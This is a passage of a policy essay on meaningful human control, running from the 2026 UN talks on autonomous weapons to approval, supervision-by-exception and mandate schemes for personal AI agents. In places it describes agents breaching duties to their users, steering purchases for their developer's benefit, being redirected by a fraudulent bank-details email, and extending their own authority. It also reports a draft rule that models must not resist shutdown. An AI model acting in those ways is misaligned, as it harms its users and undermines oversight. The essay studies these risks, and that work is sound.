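| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | The agent cannot raise its own price limit |
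| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself | A stop button, and a login that expires on Friday |
| A defined perimeter and military objects only | The agent works only on her own line, not on her family's |

The draft allowed a weapon to select and attack targets without a person approving each one. On this view, control consists largely of limits that people set in advance and a way to stop the weapon.

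The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wanted to keep these details. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended the measures in the July version of the text, including requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. An agent's mandate can go out of date in the same way, for example when a customer tells her agent at breakfast to renew a contract and learns at lunch that she is moving abroad.

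WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs. The last session, from 31 August to 4 September, went much as Belgium had feared. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair presenting a revised draft from which he had already dropped one contested paragraph. He moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for going forward and warned that diluting it further could endanger the whole package.

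On the final day, American and Russian diplomats weakened the text further by having the group remove a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan writes that they also removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for attention to ethics. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

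The group still adopted its report by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says that the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law and specifies how people are to exercise them. The word order had changed since December. In the new phrase, "human" qualifies only "judgment", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching it to both "judgment" and "control".

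States also read the phrase differently. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting, Turkey said the phrase should not be taken to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters a person has already authorised. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria regretted the last-minute deletions but still wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch likewise judged the text a sufficient foundation in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

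These positions reflect a disagreement about responsibility. Russia and the United States argue that existing law suffices. Others see a gap because the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as the chair told Reuters in an interview carried by ThePrint. The Stop Killer Robots campaign argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

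The Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36 had considered a veto by Russia, the United States or others close to likely. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written from a pro-treaty standpoint, traces how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had become "elaborate" and the second had been removed.

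The conference ended on 21 November by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating binding rules. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for meaningful human control. After more than ten years of talks, no treaty defines that standard, so anyone applying it to personal agents has to rely on the arguments for it rather than a settled rule.

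### From weapons to personal agents

Personal agents also face time pressure, but often because a company has chosen to impose it. A phone company decides how long its offer stands, whereas a ship's crew has only as much time as the missile's speed and the radar's range allow. The customer can also let an offer lapse and look for another one, which the crew cannot do. For most of her errands, the naval argument therefore justifies much less autonomy than it does on a ship.

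The problem of nominal approval applies almost unchanged to personal AI agents. The phone customer judges an offer that her agent has already summarised, just as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado judged a track that the software had already labelled. If the summary or the label is wrong, an honest and attentive person can approve the mistake. How often people do so when they supervise AI agents is a question for experiments. The Patriot inquiries suggest giving them some independent view of the facts, which the customer could get by opening the company's own contract page before she agrees.

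White's death also suggests that people must know which step commits them. An agent that asks for permission to "prepare the paperwork", and has standing authority to submit whatever is ready, repeats the arrangement of 2 April, because approving the preparation also triggers the submission.

Blame can also fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the rest. A personal agent's user is easy to put in this position, since terms like Grok Bot's already make her legally responsible for its calls. An approval screen also gives the company a record that she said yes, which helps shift the blame to her even when the approval could not have caught the error.

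The Red Cross's proposed ban concerns autonomous weapons that target people, and many campaigners would object to a machine deciding to kill even if it never misidentified anyone. Nothing comparable is at stake when a personal agent chooses a phone contract, and a refund can repair most mistakes. Rules strict enough for weapons would waste a customer's time on trivial purchases. They make more sense for the few personal decisions that money cannot put right, such as refusing medical treatment.

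A personal agent's principal also lacks an operator's training. Patriot crews drilled for their task and had no other job while on duty, and they still deferred to the software. Someone who approves a contract in a supermarket queue will probably defer at least as readily. Her advantage is that she often only has to say what she wants, which she knows better than anyone, whereas the crew had to establish a fact, that the object was an aircraft. Her approval is therefore most useful on questions of preference, such as whether $10 a month is worth a longer commitment, and less useful on questions of fact, such as whether the small print allows the company to raise the price.

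The user of a personal agent also has no chain of command. In a well-run army, lawyers review a weapon, testers measure its errors, officers limit its use, and a commander answers for the attack. With a personal agent, the necessary knowledge is split between the developer, who knows how the model tends to fail, and the user, who knows what she wants. Tracing requires a person who understands the system and can fairly be held responsible. A personal agent may have no such person, even if the terms of service make the user liable, because liability doesn't help her understand the system.

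The greatest difference between autonomous weapons and personal agents is who bears the risk. A commander exposes other people to danger, usually without their consent, while the user of a personal agent mostly risks her own money and time. She may reasonably decide that the hours she saves are worth an occasional bad contract, and it would be odd to force a standard of meaningful human control on her for losses she has knowingly accepted.

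However, her consent doesn't cover anyone else's losses. Suppose her agent, while disputing a plumber's bill, posts a review that falsely accuses him of fraud, or sends a landlord her flatmate's payslips to support her application for a flat. Neither the plumber nor the flatmate agreed to the risk, and neither can stop the agent. She can reasonably give it wide authority over acts where only she would bear the losses, but require it to show her the evidence and get her approval before it accuses someone or discloses another person's affairs.

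## The case for keeping a person present

A stricter rule would require the phone customer to approve every consequential act, including those that risk only her own money. Under a less demanding rule, supervision by exception, the agent handles routine business and notifies her only when something unusual comes up. Supporters of either rule want a person present while the agent works, but they disagree about how often she should have to approve what it does.

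### Approving every consequential act

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to them. They collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy, and asked how greater autonomy affects each value. More autonomy could help or hurt some values. For example, a more autonomous agent can get more done, but finding and fixing its mistakes may use up the time it saved. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They worked from other people's descriptions of agents, so they give no estimate of how often agents do harm.

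One of their examples is an agent with access to its user's bank account, which would let it buy things easily but also empty the account. They noted in early 2025 that this danger had kept technology companies from releasing agents that buy things on their own. Meta's Muse, a later agent that does shop, still asks permission before a purchase.

Mitchell and colleagues propose banning only fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. An agent one level lower on their scale decides which of its tools to use, when to use them, and whether to keep going, but its developers decide what tools it has. A bill-paying agent with a fixed set of tools belongs at this lower level even if nobody watches it. Mitchell and colleagues think such semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and they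 do not ask for a person to approve every act. Their argument still gives some support to requiring approval, because a person who approves each consequential act gives up less control.

Microsoft AI published similar draft rules for its own models, the 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. The code aims for meaningful human control over the development of superintelligence, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under the draft, the models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

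Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the clauses that matter most for agents. A model working by itself needs an agreed stopping condition, after which it can't continue or restart without renewed authorisation. It must tell people about any "durable" operation, presumably one with lasting effects, before running it. It must fail any task it could complete only by meaningfully violating the code. Say the phone customer authorises her agent to negotiate until five o'clock on Friday, and at five the company is one message away from offering $45. The agent has to stop and ask her for more time, even if the offer lapses while it waits.

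These clauses keep an agent within its authority, but they don't require a person to approve each act. An agent can tell the user about an operation before it runs without waiting for her to say yes, so a veto window might well be enough to comply. The code also ranks her preferences last, below Microsoft's own rules and the policies of the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. A shopping app's policy of asking less often could therefore override a customer's wish to approve every purchase. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft, and it describes the code as a "north star" that doesn't guarantee how its models behave today. A revised version is due towards the end of the year and is meant to guide development from 2027.

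The case for approving every consequential act therefore needs further arguments, and the most natural is consent. When a principal sets a mandate, she agrees to a description of what the agent will do, and no description covers everything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that modern agents analyse novel situations and take actions that nobody defined beforehand. If the customer said "get the price down" at breakfast, that is weak evidence that she agrees to a two-year contract the company proposed at noon. If she approves the contract itself, she has agreed to something she has seen. This argument is strong for acts she couldn't have foreseen. It is weak for acts she could have described exactly, and people do consent to those in advance, for example by setting up an automatic rent payment when they know the payee, the amount and the date.

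A second reason to ask first is that some acts can't be undone. A customer who answers too slowly usually loses something limited, such as a discount, while a wrong act may do her far more harm. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Checking was clearly worth the delay, but those people had a second source of information, which someone approving her agent's summary often lacks. Delay can also cause an irreversible loss, such as when a flat goes to a quicker applicant.

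Responsibility seems to be another reason to keep a person present. If the terms of service make a user answerable for everything her agent does, it is only fair that she decides what it does. But Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of delegation just to absorb the liability, a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A user who gets 40 requests a day and has no time to read them is in roughly that position. She would be better off with fewer requests, or with terms that put the liability on someone who could have prevented the mistake.

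The remaining argument is that people who stop doing a task forget how to do it. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge called the paradox of automation in 1983, in which machines take over the routine work and leave people the difficult cases, for which they are now out of practice. A customer who hasn't read an electricity bill in two years will struggle to judge whether the tariff her agent has found is good. Asking for her approval probably wouldn't help much, because tapping yes is poor practice for choosing a tariff. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI could have done. The customer might choose one supplier a year by herself, which would probably teach her more than approving twelve monthly payments.

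### Supervising by exception

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in detail how supervision by exception might work. Their framework is a design they have not tested on users. It describes a task by eleven characteristics, three of which largely determine how much authority an agent should get: how bad a failure would be, how far its effects can be undone, and how easily someone can check the result.

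For low-stakes tasks with reversible effects, the agent gets standing permission to act. For high-stakes tasks, it gets permission only when it needs it, for that task alone, and where appropriate only after a person approves. This permission expires because an outsider may trick the agent into misusing access it legitimately holds, and the agent can't misuse access it no longer has.

When a result is hard to check, they would split the task until each piece is easy to check. "List every tariff under $50 with at least this speed" is easier to verify than "find me a better internet deal." If a step fails, the system can give it to another agent if the step is reversible, but must stop immediately or bring in a person if it is critical and irreversible.

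They apply the same thinking to agents that hire other agents. The user can't be expected to audit an agent that their own agent hired, so at certain points an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain of delegation or stop and ask its principal for new authority. An AI has no money to pay damages, so its provider would presumably have to accept the liability.

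Even in this scheme, agents must get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, so the customer would still sign her own lease. Those who want her to approve every consequential act therefore disagree with the scheme mostly about acts that are costly or binding but that she could put right or has seen many times before.

Tomašev and colleagues think people who are asked to verify steps too often may start approving by habit, much as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually false. Each unnecessary request then makes the necessary ones less effective. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-risk or predictable work proceed without asking for approval, and make approval harder when the situation is uncertain, for example by requiring the person to give a reason. An agent that has found cheaper car insurance might ask its user to type in the new deductible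 before she can accept.

Anthropic argued similarly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that it matters more whether people can step in when needed. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, which are more attractive when they interrupt less. Its argument is also only against requiring approval for every action, which would include opening each web page. Someone who wants approval only for consequential acts can agree that such a rule would be absurd.

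### A month of household bills

Suppose the phone customer now has an agent that manages all her bills, and ten need attention this month. To approve every consequential act, she might tell it to ask before any payment of $200 or more, and before it starts, changes or ends a contract. To supervise by exception, she might instead tell it to ask when a bill is more than 20 per cent above last month's, when the payee or bank details are new, or when a contract would start or end.

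| This month's bills | Approve each consequential act | Supervise by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, $1,800, and car loan, $350, both as usual | Asks about each | Pays |
| Water, $40; phone, $48; streaming, up from $15 to $17 | Pays | Pays |
| Electricity, $310 instead of about $90 | Asks | Asks |
| Plumber, $420, with an email giving new bank details | Asks | Asks |
| Internet, $60 a month, or $45 on a two-year contract if she accepts today | Asks | Asks |
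| Car insurance, $1,100 to renew, or $940 elsewhere with a higher deductible | Asks | Asks |
| Gym, $35 a month, which she hasn't used since summer and the agent suggests cancelling | Asks | Asks |

She gets seven requests under one arrangement and five under the other. The two extra requests are for the rent and the car loan, which are large but predictable. Asking her about them adds little protection, and it means her rent goes unpaid if she is camping on the first of the month and doesn't answer.

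The plumber's bill is more dangerous, because a message about new bank details is a common way to steal a payment. Both rules send the bill to her, but she may still lose the money if the request reads "Pay plumber $420?" and doesn't mention the changed account. Under Microsoft's draft, text that a model finds in files, on web pages or in tool output carries no authority by default, so the agent could use the email as information but couldn't treat it as an instruction to pay a different account. The agent should leave the bill unpaid until she has called the plumber on a number she already had.

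Neither rule protects her from an overdraft. Say she has $2,500 in the bank on the first of the month, the insurance is due on the fifth, and her salary arrives on the fifteenth. The rent, the car loan and the cheaper insurance come to $3,090. She can afford any one of them, so if the agent shows them to her separately, she could sensibly approve all three and end up $590 short. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's steps can each seem safe and still do harm in combination. A person who approves steps one at a time would have trouble noticing this.

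### Where the views part

Whether approval is worth the delay depends less on the size of the payment than one might expect. The rent is her largest monthly bill, but she knows the due date weeks ahead, so a slow answer does no harm unless it is very slow. The internet offer involves much less money each month, but if she misses today's deadline she loses a saving of $360 over two years. Both rules refer that offer to her, so supervising by exception doesn't spare her the most harmful delay, and on bills alone the two approaches are nearly the same. Supervising by exception would help much more if the agent also haggled. Twelve messages to each of five suppliers would make 60, and without it she would have to read every one that might commit her to something.

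They differ more over who decides what counts as an exception. In this example she wrote the rule herself, and it is crude. The streaming price rose by 13 per cent, which is under her limit. Because the agent compares each bill only with the one before, six such rises would more than double the price without the agent ever asking her. She could fix this by having it compare each bill with the price on the day she wrote the rule, but she would first have to notice the problem.

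An agent that used its own judgment might catch the streaming price, but it might also decide that a hot month explains the $310 electricity bill and pay it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, which is a problem for a system that relies on them to recognise doubt. The company behind the agent could decide instead. It may know more than she does about which acts go wrong, but if it earns a commission on each new contract, it has little incentive to ask whether she wants one. Tomašev and colleagues also expect competition to give agents an incentive to skip expensive checks, and they want regulators to require some checks, including for financial transactions.

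Requiring approval for consequential acts doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to decide which acts are consequential. Her $200 threshold is one way to decide, and it is no less crude than the 20 per cent rule. In practice, the two approaches differ over acts that nobody thought to classify. Someone who favours approval will want the agent to ask about them, while someone who supervises by exception will usually let them go ahead if they look routine.

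The deepest disagreement is about whether an automated check can replace a person. Software that added up the payments would have prevented the overdraft, and software can compare the plumber's bank details with the old ones every time. Tomašev and colleagues would accept automated tests, a separate auditing agent or a panel of agents to verify work, but they warn that if everyone relies on a few underlying models, the same fault could affect all of them at once. An auditing agent built on the same model as the bill-paying agent may accept the $310 bill for the same bad reason.

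The gym membership is different because a check has no error to find. She may be planning to go back in January, or she may have been meaning to cancel for months, and software can only guess which. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want a person to specify what counts as success when a task is a matter of taste.

Someone's view of automated checks should depend on why they wanted a person to approve an agent's actions. If the reason was that a person might catch the agent's mistakes, they should be willing to hand that job to software once it catches more of them than a person does. But if they think decisions about a user's money and commitments belong to the user, a more accurate check gives them no reason to stop asking the user.

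## The case for acting alone under a mandate set in advance

Someone can believe that decisions about her money belong to her without wanting to make each one herself. A woman suing her builder may tell her lawyer to accept any settlement above $20,000, and the lawyer can negotiate while she is at work. She controls the outcome through the figure she set, and she can change it or dismiss the lawyer. A trustee has more freedom and may invest a family's money for years without asking about any single purchase, but must account for those decisions afterwards.

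A personal agent could act while its user is out of the loop. She would control it through the mandate she sets beforehand and the corrections she makes later. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats a user who delegates her powers to an agent as exercising her own autonomy. A rule that made her approve every purchase would limit that autonomy, because she could no longer decide which purchases deserve her attention.

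A client can leave a lawyer to act alone partly because the law covers much of what the client leaves unsaid. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Someone who is given $10,000 to buy goods and finds them for $9,000 can't keep the difference, even if their instructions didn't cover this. An AI agent could be disloyal by choosing a $450 product over a $425 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user might never find out, and a court can't fine software. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would place the duty of loyalty on the developer instead. The comparison with a lawyer requires some duty like this, because clients who trust their lawyers also rely on the courts to punish disloyal ones.

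### Bargains too small to approve

A small bargain may not be worth the attention it takes to approve. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents acting alone could make a huge number of such bargains possible.

The essay starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining were cheap. Suppose a café's late music costs the neighbour upstairs $50 a month in lost sleep, and turning it down would cost the café $30. Any payment between $30 and $50 would leave both better off. But their combined gain is only $20, so the deal fails if finding each other, agreeing on terms and checking that the music stays down costs more than that. Krier thinks these costs keep individuals out of most bargains and lead governments to impose blunt rules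 instead. Agents could find the affected people, negotiate almost instantly, and hold the money until the other side has done its part.

In Krier's main example, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research into tools for such agents, uses the same example in its February 2026 programme thesis, *Scaling Trust*. ARIA supposes that the pollution is worth £0.02, too little to justify drafting a contract. If a parent who valued her time at £12 an hour spent 30 seconds approving the payment, the approval would cost her 10p, five times what she received. The bargain is therefore worth making only if the agent makes it alone.

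To make this deal, the family's agent has to know about the child's asthma, decide how much to reveal through the price, and accept money for letting the truck through. Other examples in the essay require agents to have more authority. A health insurer's agent examines a customer's eating habits and offers a lower premium if her own agent will discourage sugary purchases, which would give her agent some power over her as well as the power to act for her. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition and quote a single, non-negotiable price. Each agent commits the resident it represents to a joint position that she might have rejected. These acts are consequential even when each involves very little money.

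A mandate could contain some of this. The family might let its agent sell passage to at most 20 trucks a day, and to none while the child is ill. Larger bargains need closer limits. Krier suggests that homeowners who face a developer could form a club in which each privately states the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into one offer at a common price. If everyone must agree, that price has to satisfy whoever asks for most. With minimums of $10,000, $15,000 and $30,000, each homeowner gets $30,000, and the third could raise that to $40,000 by overstating, although Krier says that overstating would only risk losing the deal. For people who name absurd prices, he proposes a fee or tax based on the price they claim. An agent that bluffed could then cost its principal money, so she would want to set the figure herself.

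Agents also can't decide who starts with which right. If the café may play music as loudly as it likes, the neighbour pays at least $30 a month for quiet. If she has a right to quiet, she pays nothing. The music gets quieter either way, but the choice of rule affects how much money she has left, and a poorer neighbour might not be able to pay at all. Krier leaves these starting rights to law and democratic politics, and wants the state to enforce contracts and forbid acts that no price should permit, such as releasing a pathogen. The provider's terms apply within the law, and the user's wishes govern only what both leave open.

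### What economists and funders add

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious version of the argument. They expect people to use agents in place of paid intermediaries, and to attempt things they otherwise wouldn't have bothered with. An agent doesn't get tired, so it could start negotiating a holiday rental 18 months ahead and keep many negotiations open at once.

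A mandate suits some tasks better than others. Someone selling a home mainly cares about the price and how soon it sells, which she can state in a sentence. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things, and may not know how she would trade one against another until she sees the house. Her agent can fail because she can't fully describe what she wants, or because it misreads what she did say. The same person might therefore let an agent sell her car without consulting her, but never let it choose her next flat.

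Shahidi and colleagues say that one of the central problems of agent design is knowing when to act and when to defer to the principal. They also distinguish an agent that the user brings from one that a platform lends her, which they compare to rented bowling shoes. The platform's agent may work better on its own site but steer her towards what the platform wants to sell. Some of the effort that agents remove was also useful. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. A reader of Krier's essay raised the same objection, arguing that the effort of applying shows real interest. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

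ARIA has put nearly £50 million behind a programme to build the infrastructure. The programme's thesis divides an agent's work into gathering requirements, negotiating, choosing a secure way to carry out the deal, and reporting back. In the first step, the agent turns a user's vague wishes into a precise policy on security and privacy, resolving contradictions with as few questions as possible. In the last step, it gives the user a checkable account of what happened. One measure of success is that people can use the tools for major interactions without regular human intervention.

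ARIA deliberately sets aside the problem of aligning agents with their users' wishes, and expects to make progress on coordination even with misaligned agents. This is reasonable for an engineering programme, but it leaves a gap in the case for mandates. For example, cryptography might prove to a borrower that a lender has deleted her financial history, but it can't prove that she would have wanted the loan.

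### Control exercised beforehand

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people can exercise substantive control over an agent before it acts. Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining requests. If she reviewed each action, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save.

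Over a week, the agent declines several meetings. Each refusal is sensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising her students well and would be dismayed to see this pattern. In terms of the tracking condition from the weapons debate, the agent responds to her immediate reasons but misses her deeper ones.

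This example counts against requiring approval for each consequential act. Approving each refusal separately would not have revealed the problem, as with the household bills that together caused an overdraft. An instruction about students, set in advance, would have protected them better than 40 approvals.

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal specify four kinds of things. The table gives examples of each for the research leader and for someone whose agent manages her household contracts.

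| What the principal specifies | Research leader's agent | Household agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first | Keep correspondence moving, but protect time for students | Lower the bills, but never lose the internet connection |
| Boundaries of its authority | May decline meetings; may not send out unpublished work | May change electricity supplier; may not sign for more than a year |
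| Considerations for cases the rules don't settle | A student's deadline outweighs a journalist's | Good customer service is worth a few dollars a month |
| Triggers for escalation | A second refusal to the same student in a month | Any offer that requires a credit check |

The research leader doesn't have to think of everything in advance. Baum and colleagues ask her to state what she can, let the agent work, inspect the results, revise the instructions and repeat. Inspection matters because people often discover what they want by seeing what the agent did. She may not think to write down that students come first until she sees a week of refusals.

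To make this possible, the system must let her give it reasons with exceptions as well as fixed rules, review its records as summarized patterns rather than thousands of separate entries, and see her changes take effect promptly. Where a high-risk agent can't meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues would postpone its use. They also hold that the principal must answer for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong. She therefore owes the neglected student an explanation, although she may not deserve blame. If the system failed to follow reasonable instructions, its provider owes the student an explanation too.

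Baum and colleagues admit that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and that a person without good tools and enough time will fail at the task. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test how many people would do the inspecting. It may be part of a research leader's job, but someone with a household agent would have to do it in their spare time.

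### Cases the mandate does not cover

No mandate can cover every case, as the phone customer found when her company offered $40 a month on a two-year contract. Human agents constantly face the same problem, and agency law deals with it through implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who must send a document overnight, to arrive by ten in the morning, for up to $100. One carrier charges $75, and another that seems more reliable charges $95. The agent probably has the authority to choose the $95 carrier. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

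The first half of this solution carries over fairly well because AI models have become good at filling gaps in instructions, but the second half doesn't, because the software has no $50 to pay. Mistakes are also more likely when circumstances change. Riedl and Desai consider an agent sent to buy eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the instruction "get the best price" is no longer enough to decide whether to buy eggs at all.

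The other answer is to have the agent escalate unusual cases, which weakens the objection considerably because the mandate then needs to cover only ordinary ones. But an agent may miss an unusual case, or ignore the limit when it reaches it. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) found that 48 per cent of the agreements in simulated negotiations with 17 openly available models breached at least one duty to the principal.

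### Sending an agent to deliberate

The most far-reaching proposals for delegation under a mandate are in politics. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes an AI that could learn a citizen's views and help her decide how to vote on hundreds of ballot questions. More speculatively, it could vote on her behalf or debate legislation with millions of other proxies. It would need to consult her only when it couldn't tell her position from her past behaviour, and she could choose how often it contacted her.

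Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, built a public website where agents do some of this. Users' agents discuss questions such as whether to ban social media for children under 15, and try to agree on a statement. Each agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a memory that it keeps across deliberations. The user also sets how often it should look for new deliberations. Each time, the agent reads the open ones, joins any where it judges that its memory tells it enough about her, and writes an opinion on her behalf, even if she doesn't know the deliberation exists. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews her about that topic before taking part.

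Every agent can read the others' opinions and propose a consensus statement, and each ranks all the proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the proposals in pairs. Suppose nine tenants' agents rank three plans for a courtyard. Four rank them garden, parking, playground; three rank them parking, playground, garden; and two rank them playground, garden, parking. The garden beats parking six to three, parking beats the playground seven to two, and the playground beats the garden five to four, so every plan loses to another. When three plans form a circle like this, the method in effect disregards the narrowest result, the playground's win over the garden, so the garden wins.

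The user can edit or withdraw anything her agent has written, and the site immediately recalculates the result. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look at it. Once a week, the site emails each user about the action by her agent that seems most likely to misrepresent her.

Low and colleagues analysed the site's records, which by May 2026 covered 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see whether the agents expressed distinct views, they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write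 more distinctive opinions, so collecting more information about a person may not help. The evidence is indirect, because a distinctive opinion can still be wrong, and the interview sample was small, at only 33 opinions. But it suggests that agents often write what the model would generate regardless of whom they represent.

The team also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using ten deliberations and two AI models as judges. The judges rated the statements from the site's method as most representative of the agents, but these statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single AI prompted to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated its statements as much less representative than the site's, while the other judge's ratings differed only slightly. The users didn't rate any of the statements.

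The most important result for the mandate view is that users rarely made corrections. In Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, only eight of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Low and Duys write that they had planned revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the part that mattered most. They concluded that getting people to return at all was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views faithfully. This is their judgment from running the site, not a measured comparison of the three tasks.

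Some of the other 83 users may have agreed with everything their agents wrote. Others may not have cared, since nothing depended on the outcome. People would presumably check more carefully if an agent were spending their money. But the site has no way to distinguish satisfied users from those who never looked, and it counts both as consenting. Both Habermolt and the oversight that Baum and colleagues describe rely on people coming back. If they don't, the agent has little besides the initial mandate to guide it.

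Even users who return can't easily fix their agents' past opinions. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not its old ones. The user has to find and fix those one by one, and the more active her agent has been, the more there are. A human representative who had misunderstood her could at least go back to the people concerned and correct the mistake. Low and colleagues suggest recording which part of an agent's memory shaped each opinion, so that one correction could update every opinion it affects.

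### From a recorded view to authority

Even a user who reads every opinion may approve a view that she formed because of how the agent interviewed her. Low and Duys describe a parent who leans towards a social media ban when the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health, and against it when the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to write down and how to interpret a vague answer.

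Pollsters and human representatives influence answers too, and an agent could reduce the effect by asking both questions. It would then record that the parent is worried but distrusts state control, which is more accurate than either answer alone. Low and Duys suggest tying every claim about a participant's beliefs to her actual words. These are good remedies for one interview, but a million agents using the same model and the same interview can all push people in the same direction. With a thousand human canvassers, the slants differ and partly cancel out.

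Even an agent that predicted its user's views perfectly would need permission to act on them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge confers authority. A husband who always knows what his wife will order may order for her at dinner, but he can't sign a lease for her just because he is sure she would like the flat.

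A defender of mandates can accept this, because they hold that the agent's authority comes from the principal's instructions and that prediction only helps the agent carry them out. The phone customer who tells her agent to accept anything under $50 has authorised the deal, however well or badly the agent knows her. This reply is weaker for Habermolt. A user who switches on automatic participation lets her agent speak wherever it is confident, so the agent decides how far its own authority extends. She could more plausibly say she had authorised its opinions if she had listed the subjects it could speak on.

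She would also have to say what kind of representative she wants. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws on an old distinction in political theory between a delegate, who acts as the people they represent would, and a trustee, who follows their own judgment of what is best. Suppose a tenant supports a rent freeze, but her agent calculates that it would leave her worse off. Even if the agent predicts her opinion correctly, it still needs to be told whether to argue for the freeze, as a delegate should, or against it, as a trustee should.

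Her permission also doesn't oblige other people to accept her agent. A shop may be happy to deal with it, but a vote cast by the agent would help decide what happens to everyone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on AI models of individual citizens, argues that people should control the models, code and data that represent them, but does not recommend that autonomous AI take political decisions.

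Delegating political discussion to an agent can also harm the citizen herself. AI Frontiers warns that people form political views by discussing them, so someone whose proxy does the discussing may never form any. Low and Duys agree that much of the value of deliberation lies in taking part, but reply that most people are absent from most decisions that affect them. An agent that speaks for her is probably an improvement for a tenant who works nights and has never been able to attend her building's meetings. But a neighbour who used to attend and now sends an agent misses arguments that might have changed her mind.

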